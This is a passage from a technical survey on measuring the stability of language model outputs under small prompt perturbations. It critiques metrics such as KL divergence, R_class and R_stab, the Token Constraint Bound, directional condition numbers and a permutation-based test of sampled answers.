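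Some edits should change only part of the answer. If a user writes "colour" instead of "color", the reply may reasonably use British spelling but should not give different medical advice.

### What counts as a different answer

Exact match, which checks whether two answers are identical, is easy to compute but counts any change of wording as a failure. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats, which round numbers differently. On arithmetic problems, TinyLlama, a small model, wrote identical text in both formats for 41% of prompts but reached the same final number for 58%. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for 26.2% of prompts, but running the programs gave the same outcome for 97.6%.

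Exact match can also miss a change, because a greedy answer, like a classifier's label, can stay the same while its probability falls. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues added noise to models' weights, scores based on whether each answer was right or wrong stayed flat over a range of noise levels, while scores based on the probabilities changed smoothly.

Similarity of wording or meaning gives partial credit, which can be too generous. One wrong character, for example, can make a program useless while hardly affecting its similarity to the original. In *VeriCache*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compressed the intermediate results that a model stores and reuses while writing. With fourfold compression, a word-overlap score stayed above 75% of its original level, but the share of code changes in a valid format fell almost to zero. Fully correct function calls, which models use to operate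 other software, fell below 10% of their original level.

The comparison should match what people will do with the answer. It makes sense to compare final numbers for a maths problem and test results for code. Open-ended advice needs a judgement about meaning, which may come from embeddings, another language model or a person. The remaining option is to compare the probabilities of the next token or the whole answer.

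### From one token to a whole answer

Let P and Q be the output distributions for the original and perturbed prompts. KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over answers y drawn from P. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

ln[P(y)/Q(y)] = Σ_t ln[P(y_t|y_{<t})/Q(y_t|y_{<t})]

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. The term for position t doesn't depend on later tokens, so their probabilities add up to 1 and drop out. For a fixed y_{<t}, averaging the term over y_t gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the earlier tokens as well gives the chain rule:

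KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_{y_{<t}∼P}[KL(P(·|y_{<t})‖Q(·|y_{<t}))]

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the same proof. The earlier tokens come from P, the distribution for the original prompt. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the direction of the divergence determines which distribution they come from, so swapping P and Q would average over answers to the perturbed prompt instead.

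If each next-token divergence averages 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2 nats. An answer to the original prompt is then typically about e² ≈ 7 times as likely under P as under Q. Yao and colleagues found that compression caused a divergence of about 0.023 nats per token, which grew to about 6 nats after 250 tokens. Typical answers were then about 400 times less likely than without compression.

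Exact match also becomes less useful as outputs get longer. If two 200-token answers have a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, given that they have agreed so far, the chance that all 200 tokens match is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. In the other 87% of pairs, the two answers may still mean the same thing.

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) compared ordinary greedy decoding with a faster method that checks several guessed tokens at once, which changes the rounding. The most likely token changed at about 7 in 1,000 positions. If each position carried this risk independently, 59% of 128-token answers would differ. The measured share was 60%, but the close match is partly luck, because they estimated the rate from arithmetic problems, and only 41% of the test answers to such problems differed.

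A large divergence between whole answers doesn't show that their meaning has changed. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) includes the standard result that processing two sets of outputs in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them. Reducing each answer to its final recommendation is one such process, so a divergence of 2 nats between the full texts could fall to zero between the recommendations.

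The divergence can also be tiny when the meaning changes a lot. Suppose the opening word determines whether a model recommends surgery or physiotherapy, and rewording the prompt moves the probabilities from 50:50 to 60:40. If nothing else changes, the divergence over the whole answer is only 0.02 nats, but one patient in ten gets different advice.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that an answer has any given property can differ between P and Q by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the limit is 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats it is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Dividing the total KL by the number of tokens makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the bound doesn't apply to the resulting average. The average can also be the same for a slight change at every token as for a complete change at one.

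KL divergence between whole answers is of little use with greedy decoding. Each prompt has only one possible answer, so the divergence is zero if the two answers match and infinite if they don't. Sampling methods that remove unlikely tokens can also make it infinite.

### Why sampling needs a baseline

Rauba and colleagues explain that comparing one answer before a perturbation with one after it can't show that the perturbation had an effect. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Two answers to the unchanged prompt disagree 48% of the time, so 50% disagreement after a paraphrase would hardly be evidence of instability. The evaluator has to compare how much answers differ after a perturbation with how much answers to the same prompt differ.

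Temperature 0 doesn't always remove the need for a baseline. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The server had processed varying numbers of requests together, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore the rounding. When the researchers made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

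The position of the first difference also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that more than 90% of a model's answers to maths problems varied between hardware and software settings in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. With higher precision, the answers also tended to diverge later, which limited the effect on the final result.

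An early token can change everything the model writes after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model asked to name the British head of state. It will probably name Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, but King Charles if it writes 2024.

To find such forking tokens, they took an answer from GPT-3.5, replaced one token at a time with a likely alternative, and let the model finish the answer many times from there. In one case, most continuations from points before the 34th token ended with the correct actor's name, while nearly all from later points ended with a wrong one. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks. A small change in probability at one of these positions can change hundreds of later tokens, so counting each one separately exaggerates the direct effect of the perturbation.

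### Maloyan's R_class and R_stab

Maloyan's thesis turns these choices into two formal measures. R_class is for systems that produce one definite output for each input, such as a verdict or a greedy answer. Let h(x) be that output. Then

R_class(h) = E_x[1 − max_{x′} 1{h(x) ≠ h(x′)}]

The maximum is taken over every x′ within distance ε of x, and 1{…} is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. R_class is therefore the share of inputs whose output stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. Any change in output lowers the score, even when the edit should change the answer. With a Levenshtein limit of 1, for example, a model is penalised for correctly changing its answer when the word "not" is added.

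Maloyan proves a bound on V, the probability that a perturbed input gives an undesirable output:

V ≤ 1 − R_class

The bound assumes that unperturbed inputs never give an undesirable output and that every perturbation stays within the neighbourhood. Any undesirable output must then differ from the original output, which can happen only for inputs classed as unstable under R_class. If R_class is 0.9, V is at most 10%. If a share β of unperturbed inputs give undesirable outputs, the bound rises by β.

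Computing R_class exactly is rarely possible. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2 million prompts at a Hamming distance of 1 and 1.9 trillion at a distance of 2. If a search misses a harmful edit, the estimate of R_class is too high and the limit on V is too low, so the guarantee no longer holds. Maloyan also proves that the average over sampled inputs converges to R_class, but the proof assumes the exact worst case is known for each input.

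If a deterministic step processes the output of an earlier step, the whole system's R_class is at least as high as the earlier step's, because identical intermediate outputs always produce identical final outputs. Extracting a verdict from a greedy answer can therefore raise R_class but never lower it.

R_stab compares probabilities instead of finished outputs:

1. Generate a greedy answer y* to the original prompt x.
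2. At each position t, compute the next-token distribution after x and the first t − 1 tokens of y*. Do the same after the perturbed prompt x′, using the same tokens from y*.
3. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions at each position, and average it over the T positions. Call the result D_T(x, x′).
4. Find the largest D_T in the neighbourhood, subtract it from 1, and average over prompts.

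The stability score is R_stab = E_x[1 − max_{x′} D_T(x, x′)]. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q is ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q. With base-2 logarithms, it lies between 0 and 1 even if one distribution gives a token zero probability.

Teacher forcing, which supplies the same earlier tokens after both prompts, separates the direct effect of the prompt from the effects of different earlier tokens. But the score can stay high even when the model's answer reverses. Suppose the original prompt leads to "Yes" followed by 199 tokens of explanation, and a paraphrase leads to "No". The first position has a divergence of 1. If the remaining distributions match once "Yes" is in place, D_T is 1/200 and the prompt scores 0.995, although the model now gives the opposite answer. With a 20-token answer, the same reversal would give a score of 0.95.

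The score also depends on the reference answer. Maloyan notes that D_T(x, x′) generally differs from D_T(x′, x) and that generating y* differently can change the result, so a comparison between models must use the same procedure throughout.

He proves much less about R_stab. Both measures are monotonic, so a model's score can't fall if its worst-case change gets no larger on any input. This follows from the definitions, and he treats it as a consistency check. No bound on V in terms of R_stab is known, and he describes finding one as an open problem. Pinsker's inequality doesn't provide such a bound, because it requires the divergence between whole answers, while D_T averages over positions along a single answer.

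### What an extension must specify

To extend a stability measure from classifiers to generated text, an evaluator must specify:

- which edits count as small, including the distance, its limit, and the tokeniser or embedding model behind it
- whether a user could send the perturbed input
- which edits should leave the answer unchanged, which should change it, and who decides
- the temperature, any rule for removing unlikely tokens, and the maximum length of an answer
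- whether to compare exact text, probabilities, meaning or the result of a task
- for probabilities, the type and direction of the divergence, and which earlier tokens the model sees at each position
- how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same, on the same software and hardware
- how to combine the results over tokens, edits and prompts, and whether a search for the worst edit is exact

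## Measuring a language model from its internal states

A language model turns a prompt's embeddings, layer by layer, into vectors called hidden states. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the next token. With white-box access, an evaluator can differentiate every step up to those probabilities without generating a full answer. Evaluators outside the developer can do this only for models with downloadable weights.

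Three recent measures perturb different parts of this computation:

| Measure | What changes | What the evaluator tracks | Sign of stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence measure (FI) | Pixels, embeddings or weights | Loss for the predicted answer | Low score |
| Token Constraint Bound | Final hidden state | Next-token probabilities | High score |
| Directional condition number | Embeddings of the prompt | Final hidden state | Low score |

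None of the three changes the words of a prompt, so their relevance to typing errors and paraphrases needs separate evidence.

### FI with a few answer classes

Dai and colleagues compute FI for one next-token prediction at a time. They define a few classes to suit the task, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but most of the probability usually falls on a few of them. For a multiple-choice question, the classes are the letters A to D, and for toxicity, there could be one class of neutral tokens and one of toxic tokens. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an image classifier.

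The choice of classes limits what FI can detect. Suppose the four letters have a total probability of 0.95, and a perturbation cuts it to 0.10 because the model now tends to start with an apology. If the letters keep their proportions, their probabilities normalized over the four classes stay the same, and FI does not detect the perturbation. With only two classes, FI again depends only on the model's confidence.

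For longer answers, Dai and colleagues sample several beginnings from the model, compute FI for the next token after each, and average the results. This gives a score FI_l for each position l. They then either average the scores over the first L positions or use a discounted sum:

(1 − γ) Σ_l γ^l FI_l

With γ = 0.9, the first ten tokens carry 65% of the weight. The paper's experiment with longer answers used ten sampled responses and only the first five positions.

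Harmless choices of wording can dominate these averages. FI's ceiling, (1 − P)/P, is 0.11 for a predicted token with probability P = 0.9 but 9 for one with P = 0.1. Suppose the first word of a five-token answer has probability 0.1 because ten words would work equally well, and the other four tokens each have probability 0.9. The average ceiling is then 1.9, and nearly all of it comes from the first word.

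Like Maloyan's R_stab, the average misses later changes caused by a different early token, because the sampled beginnings come from the unperturbed model. FI also uses the worst direction separately at each position, so there may be no single perturbation that produces the average score.

### Masking image patches

Dai and colleagues tested FI on Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They covered the ten highest-scoring patches of each image and measured accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with patches chosen by the Jacobian norm and by a saliency map, another method based on gradients.

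| Type of question | No patches covered | FI | Jacobian norm | Saliency map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action recognition | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Attribute comparison | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Attribute recognition | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Celebrity recognition | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Function reasoning | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Covering the FI patches did the most damage in four of the five categories, often by a wide margin, so FI found patches that matter to the answer. It is less clear whether the model is unstable at those patches, because covering a patch is not a small change. A model whose output was stable under all small changes would still fail to recognise a celebrity whose face was hidden. The comparison also did not test covering random patches on the main object.

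One case study shows the scores pixel by pixel. Asked about a food chain, Qwen-VL gave "bat star" a probability of 0.72 and "kelp" 0.28. Dai and colleagues then covered the ten highest-scoring patches, which changed the probabilities to 0.43 and 0.57 and the answer from right to wrong. They judged that the rest of the image still contained the information needed to answer.

The FI map for this image has values between 0 and 1 in the background and up to 4.9 around the kelp and starfish. But at a confidence of 0.72, FI can be at most 0.28/0.72 = 0.39. Each pixel has three colour channels and the question has four answers, so every pixel should score exactly 0.39 if the channels affect the answers in three independent ways, and less otherwise.

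The paper's appendix doesn't specify the normalisation, the cutoff for small singular values or the numerical precision behind the map. Several differences in computation could explain the higher values:

- The program may have used the letters' probabilities within the whole vocabulary, without rescaling them to sum to 1. The limit is then 1/P(c), so a score of 4.9 is possible if the predicted letter's unscaled probability was at most about 0.20.
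- The program may have kept the singular value that should be zero, which in the simplest case raises the score to 1.39. If it also computed the loss gradient separately in low precision, dividing a rounding error by a tiny singular value could add much more.
- The map may show sums over neighbouring pixels, or rescaled scores.

None of these would undo the effect of the masking, but they would make the differences between pixels depend partly on how the program computed the map.

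Dai and colleagues also compared prompts. FI values rose when the prompt asked the model to consider every detail of the image and fell when it asked the model to focus on the main entities rather than noise. They interpret the lower values as greater stability. A simpler possibility is that the second prompt made the model more confident, which lowers the maximum possible FI value for every pixel. Comparing the answer probabilities under the two prompts would help determine which explanation is right. Even with the second prompt, covering just two patches led to wrong answers.

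### Perturbing embeddings in Pythia

The test on text used four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues scored each embedding dimension of a question's first token, then attacked the top 0.1% of dimensions. These embeddings have 512 to 2,048 dimensions, so the attack changed only one or two numbers. (The paper describes the attack as minimising the loss for the predicted answer, which would strengthen that answer. Presumably it did the opposite.)

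FI led to the lowest accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, but the evidence is weak. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and many scores are between 20% and 28%. Without the accuracy before the attack, we can't tell how much of the error the attack caused. For the largest model, FI's scores were only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points below those of the Jacobian norm. A score near 25% has a standard error of 1.4 points even with 1,000 questions per subject.

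The differences were larger for the smallest model, but FI didn't always perform best there. On business questions, accuracy fell to 0.2% with the saliency map, compared with 11.0% with FI and 11.3% with the Jacobian norm. Lower accuracy means a better choice of dimensions in this test, so the saliency map's 0.2% was the best result in the table, although Dai and colleagues treat it as a sign that the saliency map is unreliable.

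FI also applies to weights. Zeroing the 2–3% of Qwen2-7B's weights with the highest FI cut its performance on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by up to 75%, while removing a random 5% often made almost no difference. This is good evidence that FI can find important weights, though a comparison with selecting weights by size or gradient would show whether it beats these simpler methods.

### Deriving the Token Constraint Bound

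In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the final hidden state h. The output matrix W has one row w_i for each token i, and the token's logit is w_i·h. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities o_i.

A small change Δh changes each logit by w_i·Δh. Let μ = Σ_j o_j w_j be the average of the rows, weighted by probability. Differentiating softmax gives

Δo_i ≈ o_i (w_i − μ)·Δh

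A token's probability therefore changes quickly if the token is already likely and its row is far from the average. The gradient of o_i is o_i(w_i − μ), and adding up the squared lengths of these gradients gives the squared Jacobian norm:

‖J‖² = Σ_i o_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²

To first order, the change in the probabilities has an ℓ2 length of at most ‖J‖‖Δh‖. It stays within a tolerance ε if ‖Δh‖ is at most

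δ_TCB = ε/‖J‖

The Token Constraint Bound is the reciprocal of the Jacobian norm used for classifiers, applied to the last layer, so a larger value is supposed to mean more stability.

For two tokens whose rows are one unit apart, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average row is 0.1 from the likely token's row and 0.9 from the other. This gives ‖J‖² = 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0162 and a bound of 7.9ε. If both probabilities are 0.5, the bound is 2.8ε, so in this example the more confident prediction has the larger bound, as it should.

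If 1,000 tokens are equally likely and each one's row is one unit from the average, each token contributes 0.001² to the sum. ‖J‖² is then 0.001, and the bound is about 32ε. This is the highest of the three scores, even though the slightest change to h can make a different token the most likely.

The bound rises because it measures how much individual probabilities move, and each of the 1,000 is too small to move far. It doesn't measure how far h can move before another token overtakes the top one. The logits are linear in h, so an evaluator can compute that distance exactly, as for a linear classifier, by dividing the top token's logit lead over each rival by the distance between their rows and taking the smallest result. This requires the same matrix and forward pass as the bound.

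| Next-token probabilities | Token Constraint Bound | Distance at which the top token can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 7.9ε | 2.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.8ε | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.001 | 32ε | 0 |

Liu and colleagues set ε to 1.0 in all their experiments and compare only relative values. A tolerance of 1.0 is very loose, since the ℓ2 distance between two probability distributions is at most 1.41. It allows probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to become 0.19 and 0.81. A smaller ε would shrink every score by the same factor without changing the ranking.

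### Correlation with effective vocabulary size

The effective vocabulary size is 1/Σ_i o_i². It is 1,000 for 1,000 equally likely tokens and about 1.2 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If n tokens are equally likely and their rows all lie at distance r from the average, the Token Constraint Bound is ε√n/r, so the bound grows with the square root of the effective vocabulary size.

The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B agree with this. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size and −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits, so a high bound mostly meant that the model was unsure of the next token. Across 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, the correlations were only 0.08 with the effective vocabulary size and 0.62 with the logit gap.

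Liu and colleagues describe these as two regimes and say that flatness drives stability in the first. But someone who sees only the score can't tell the regimes apart, because a bound of 7.9ε could come from a 90% preference for one of two tokens or from a flat distribution over 62.

Another experiment shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues put 16 prefixes before the same continuation and found that the bound rose almost linearly with the prefix's distance in meaning from a reference prefix (R² = 0.91). They present this as a way to measure how well a prompt fits. If that is right, the prefixes that fit worse were scored as more stable.

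In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues checked the role of the output matrix by keeping the probabilities fixed and moving the rows of the ten strongest competitors either halfway toward the top token's row or the same distance away from it. For 90% of prompts, the bound was highest with the rows close together and lowest with them far apart. This confirms that the formula depends on more than the probabilities, but it doesn't test whether the model's answers are stable.

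### Using the bound to improve prompts

The most relevant evidence for input stability comes from experiments with paraphrases, synonyms, reordered examples and distracting sentences. Liu and colleagues divided questions into those the model answered confidently and those that were ambiguous, meaning that its accuracy was low or variable, or that the bound was low. The table gives results with the original prompts. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

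| Questions | Average bound | Accuracy | Worst accuracy under perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, confident | 772 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| MMLU, ambiguous | 1,983 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| GSM8K, confident | 2,407 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, ambiguous | 3,413 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The ambiguous questions have higher average bounds in both datasets, although accuracy on them is much more fragile. One likely reason is that the bound grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, so a few very confident predictions can dominate an average, and medians would be safer.

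Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompts for the ambiguous questions to raise both accuracy and the bound. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.70, worst accuracy under perturbation from 0.15 to 0.30, and the average bound from 1,983 to 2,734. In another comparison, worst accuracy was 0.40 for prompts chosen for the probability of the correct answer and 0.65 for prompts chosen with the bound. This is encouraging, but the rewriting also targeted accuracy, so the bound may not account for all of the improvement.

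A wrong answer can have a high bound. One GSM8K problem is to find how many branches Felix trimmed per tree. With the original wording, the model was always right and the bound was 8.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that Felix works seven days a week cut accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 47. With an instruction to use algebra and no worked examples, the model was still always wrong, and the bound was 49,450.

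The bound may be more useful for following one answer as the model writes it. When Liu and colleagues asked for the word "banana" five times, sharp drops in the bound often coincided with a jump in the second most likely token's probability. The bound could stay high when the model was in a repetitive loop. The probabilities alone would show much of this, and the exact distance to the next tie would be easier to interpret than the bound.

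### The directional condition number

An evaluator can also perturb the embeddings of the prompt and see how far the final hidden state moves. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, do this one direction at a time. Let f(x) be the final hidden state for embeddings x, and let v be a direction of length 1. The absolute directional condition number is

κ = ‖J(x)v‖ ≈ ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖/ε for small ε

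Here J is the Jacobian of f and ε is the step size, not a tolerance. Using the hidden state avoids choices about temperature and sampling. The largest κ over all directions is J's largest singular value. For the prompt "The capital of France is" in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value was 615 and the smallest was almost zero.

A smaller ε gives a better estimate in ordinary calculus, but on a computer it eventually gives a worse one. A computer can store only certain numbers, and a change much smaller than the gap between them disappears when the result is rounded. Near 0.01, the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ in BFloat16, a 16-bit format common for language models. It is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the 32-bit format Float32 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the 64-bit format Float64.

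A slightly larger change survives in some of the embedding's values, and the rounding errors then differ from those in the original run. If this difference moves the final hidden state by η, it contributes about η/ε to the estimate. If η is 10⁻⁴ and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the rounding errors alone give an estimate of a million. A true κ of 615 would move the hidden state by only 6 × 10⁻⁸, far less than the rounding errors do. To keep the error below a tenth of the true value, ε would have to be at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

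Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | What happens to the perturbation | Estimate of κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Rounding removes it | Zero |
| Chaotic | Rounding errors outweigh its effect | Often far too high, and similar in all directions |
| Signal-dominated | Its own effect outweighs rounding errors | Depends on the direction, as the Jacobian predicts |

At a step of 0.1, directions with large singular values changed the hidden state more than the others did. At a step of 10⁻¹⁰, very different directions, including a random one, produced similar growth through the layers. In the early layers, tiny perturbations either died out or grew rapidly.

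### Plateaus and jumps

Islam and colleagues examined the smallest scales by moving the embeddings along a line in tiny steps and dividing each change in the hidden state by the step size. They used 100 prompts from each of two datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 from each for GPT-OSS-20B. The median ratio was zero for all four pairs of model and dataset, but the mean ranged from 260,000 to 8.8 million, because most steps had no effect and a few caused sudden jumps.

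The jumps look very large only because the steps were so small. In three of the four cases, the hidden state never moved more than 0.00034 from its starting point, and in the fourth it moved at most 0.015. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between the top two logits stayed the same to four decimal places. An evaluator who reported only the mean would make the model look very unstable even though its next token was not close to changing.

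The largest step that left Llama's hidden state exactly unchanged averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over all 4,096 singular directions. It varied by only about a factor of three across most of them, although the singular values ranged from 615 to nearly zero. In a separate sweep of one plane, the limits ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹. This is a factor of four, although the paper calls it four orders of magnitude. Such limits reflect the number format and rounding, and provide little information about the function the model has learned.

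Rounding can still matter when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed an embedding with nearly equal top logits and tested a fine grid of points around it. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the regions sharing a top token broke up into roughly 800 pieces. They chose the tie deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ties occur in normal use, but it helps explain why answers can vary at temperature 0.

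A stability measure should usually exclude the chaotic regime, because replacing even one token moves its embedding millions of times further than these steps do. The same regimes appear in other number formats, but they begin at larger steps in BFloat16 and smaller steps in Float64, so a step that works in Float32 may have no effect in BFloat16.

Islam and colleagues reduce the error by adding small random noise to both the original and the perturbed embeddings and averaging over many runs. For the direction with a true κ of 615, a single run gave an estimate of more than 900, and averaging 10 runs lowered it to about 600. With white-box access, computing J(x)v by automatic differentiation is simpler and needs no step size. An evaluator who uses finite differences should try a wide range of step sizes and trust the estimate only where it stays about the same from one step size to the next.

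### Hidden states have no fixed scale

Doubling every number in a model's final hidden state and halving every number in its output matrix leaves the logits unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But this rescaling doubles both the Token Constraint Bound, which suggests more stability, and the directional condition number, which suggests less. Neither measure is therefore safe for comparing two models unless something fixes the scale of their hidden states.

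Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that any reversible linear change of coordinates can alter distances between hidden states without altering the model's behaviour. He instead measures a change in a hidden state by its Fisher length, and tests how well this length predicts the KL divergence after small changes. In 99 measurements on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

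At the final hidden state, the Fisher metric also gives a more sensible result for flat distributions. The sum of its eigenvalues is Σ_i o_i‖w_i − μ‖², which differs from the formula behind the Token Constraint Bound only in that the probabilities aren't squared. For the three distributions in the earlier table, the sum is 0.09, 0.25 and 1, so the flat distribution is now the most sensitive. This sum still depends on the scale of the hidden state. Only the Fisher length of a specific change avoids that dependence, so the evaluator needs a realistic change to measure, such as the one a paraphrase causes. With a paraphrase available, it is easier to run the model on it and compare the output probabilities directly.

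### Stability margins in attention

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, derive a margin from attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Attention computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, and the weights depend on the current token's own embedding x_t. Agarwal and colleagues treat this average as a prediction of x_t and study the remaining error. If embeddings were single numbers, the error would change with x_t at the rate

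m_t = 1 − a·Var_t

Here Var_t is the weighted variance of the earlier values, and a depends on the attention weights' parameters. If a is positive and the variance is large enough, m_t reaches zero and the mapping from embedding to error is no longer reversible. Agarwal and colleagues call m_t the "margin", and they call the tokens with the smallest margin "support tokens". For real embeddings, a matrix replaces m_t.

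The researchers trained a model with 27.5 million parameters, adding a penalty for small margins, and then added Gaussian noise to its embeddings. Without noise, the penalty hardly changed perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Under the strongest noise, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a factor of 365 with the penalty and 776 without it. On simple books, the factors were 131 and 413. The penalty helped, but a 365-fold rise still takes perplexity to about 5,700, not far from the 8,192 of a model that guesses uniformly from its vocabulary.

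The result supports the penalty as a training method more than the margin as a stability measure. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the margin term disappears in the deeper layers of a standard language model, because those layers compute their attention weights from the previous layer. For training, they therefore attached a separate attention layer to the embeddings. An evaluator can't simply measure the same margin directly in an existing model. An evaluator could test the margin as a stability measure by checking whether noise on the support tokens does more damage than equal noise on other tokens.

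### Stability of representations

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses "stability" to mean the consistency of a model's internal representations. Its method, Shesha, represents each input as a vector and splits the vector's features into two halves. It computes the distances between all pairs of inputs using each half separately, then correlates the two sets. A high correlation means both halves arrange the inputs in much the same way. This version doesn't change any inputs, so a high correlation doesn't imply that the output would stay the same after a typing error.

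Across 2,463 configurations, Shesha had almost no overall correlation (−0.01) with a standard measure of similarity between representations. However, the correlation was 0.76 after random transformations and −0.47 after compression.

Raju also tested whether Shesha predicts how well people can steer a model by adding a vector to its representations. The tests used models that turn sentences into vectors and don't write answers. A version of Shesha that uses task labels had correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 with steering success. The version without labels had a correlation of 0.77 on artificial data but only 0.10 and 0.35 on two real tasks.

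*SALMAN* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to input stability and ranks inputs by how much the model distorts distances between inputs and outputs.

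## Measuring a language model from its sampled answers

An evaluator with only black-box access can send a model two versions of a prompt and compare the answers. One answer to each version isn't enough, because answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this variation for several models on a reasoning task about "in front of" and "behind". The table shows how often two answers agreed.

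| Model | Same prompt twice | Equivalent prompts | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 85.7% | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 72.5% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% | 7.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B's answers disagree far more often than GPT-4.1's across equivalent prompts, but most of that disagreement occurs even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording the prompt adds slightly less disagreement for Qwen3.5-9B than for GPT-4.1. This added disagreement is an imperfect basis for comparison, because a model that often disagrees with itself has less agreement left for rewording to reduce.

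These percentages come from many prompts. To find out whether a perturbation affects the answers to one prompt, the evaluator has to sample several answers to both the original and the perturbed prompt. The usual criterion is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the perturbation had no effect. With one answer to each prompt, there are only two ways to assign the answers to the prompts, so a test that compares these assignments can't give a p-value below 0.5.

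### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues developed a test of this kind, called distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA):

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
2. Convert every answer to an embedding. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of original answers (the set P₀), and of each original answer with each perturbed one (the set P₁).
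3. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence ω between the distributions of P₀ and P₁. This is the effect size.
4. Pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two sets of k, and recompute ω. Do this B times.
5. Count the random splits whose ω is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

P₀ shows how much the answers vary even when the input is unchanged. If the perturbation has no effect, all 2k answers come from the same distribution, and the actual split is no more likely than any other to have an unusually large ω. Step 4 needs no further model calls.

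An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), shuffled the similarity scores instead of the answers. That isn't valid, because shuffling treats the scores as independent, but one unusual answer lowers every score computed from it.

### How many answers to sample

Three answers per prompt can be split in only 20 ways, so the exact p-value can't fall below 1/20 = 0.05. (With random splits, the estimate can dip slightly lower by luck.)

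Even a complete change in the model's advice may not produce this minimum. Suppose a model recommends rest in all three original answers and surgery in all three perturbed ones, and similarity is 1 for the same advice and 0 for different advice. P₀ then contains only ones and P₁ only zeros, so ω is 1, its maximum. But exchanging the two sets also gives ω = 1, so two of the 20 splits are equally extreme and the p-value is 0.10.

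| Answers per prompt | Possible splits | Smallest possible p | p for the complete reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

Detecting a smaller change takes many more answers. If each answer is yes or no, we can use the standard test for comparing two percentages. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, we need about 30 answers per prompt to tell 60% "yes" from 90%, about 350 to tell 60% from 70%, and about 37,500 to tell 60% from 61%.

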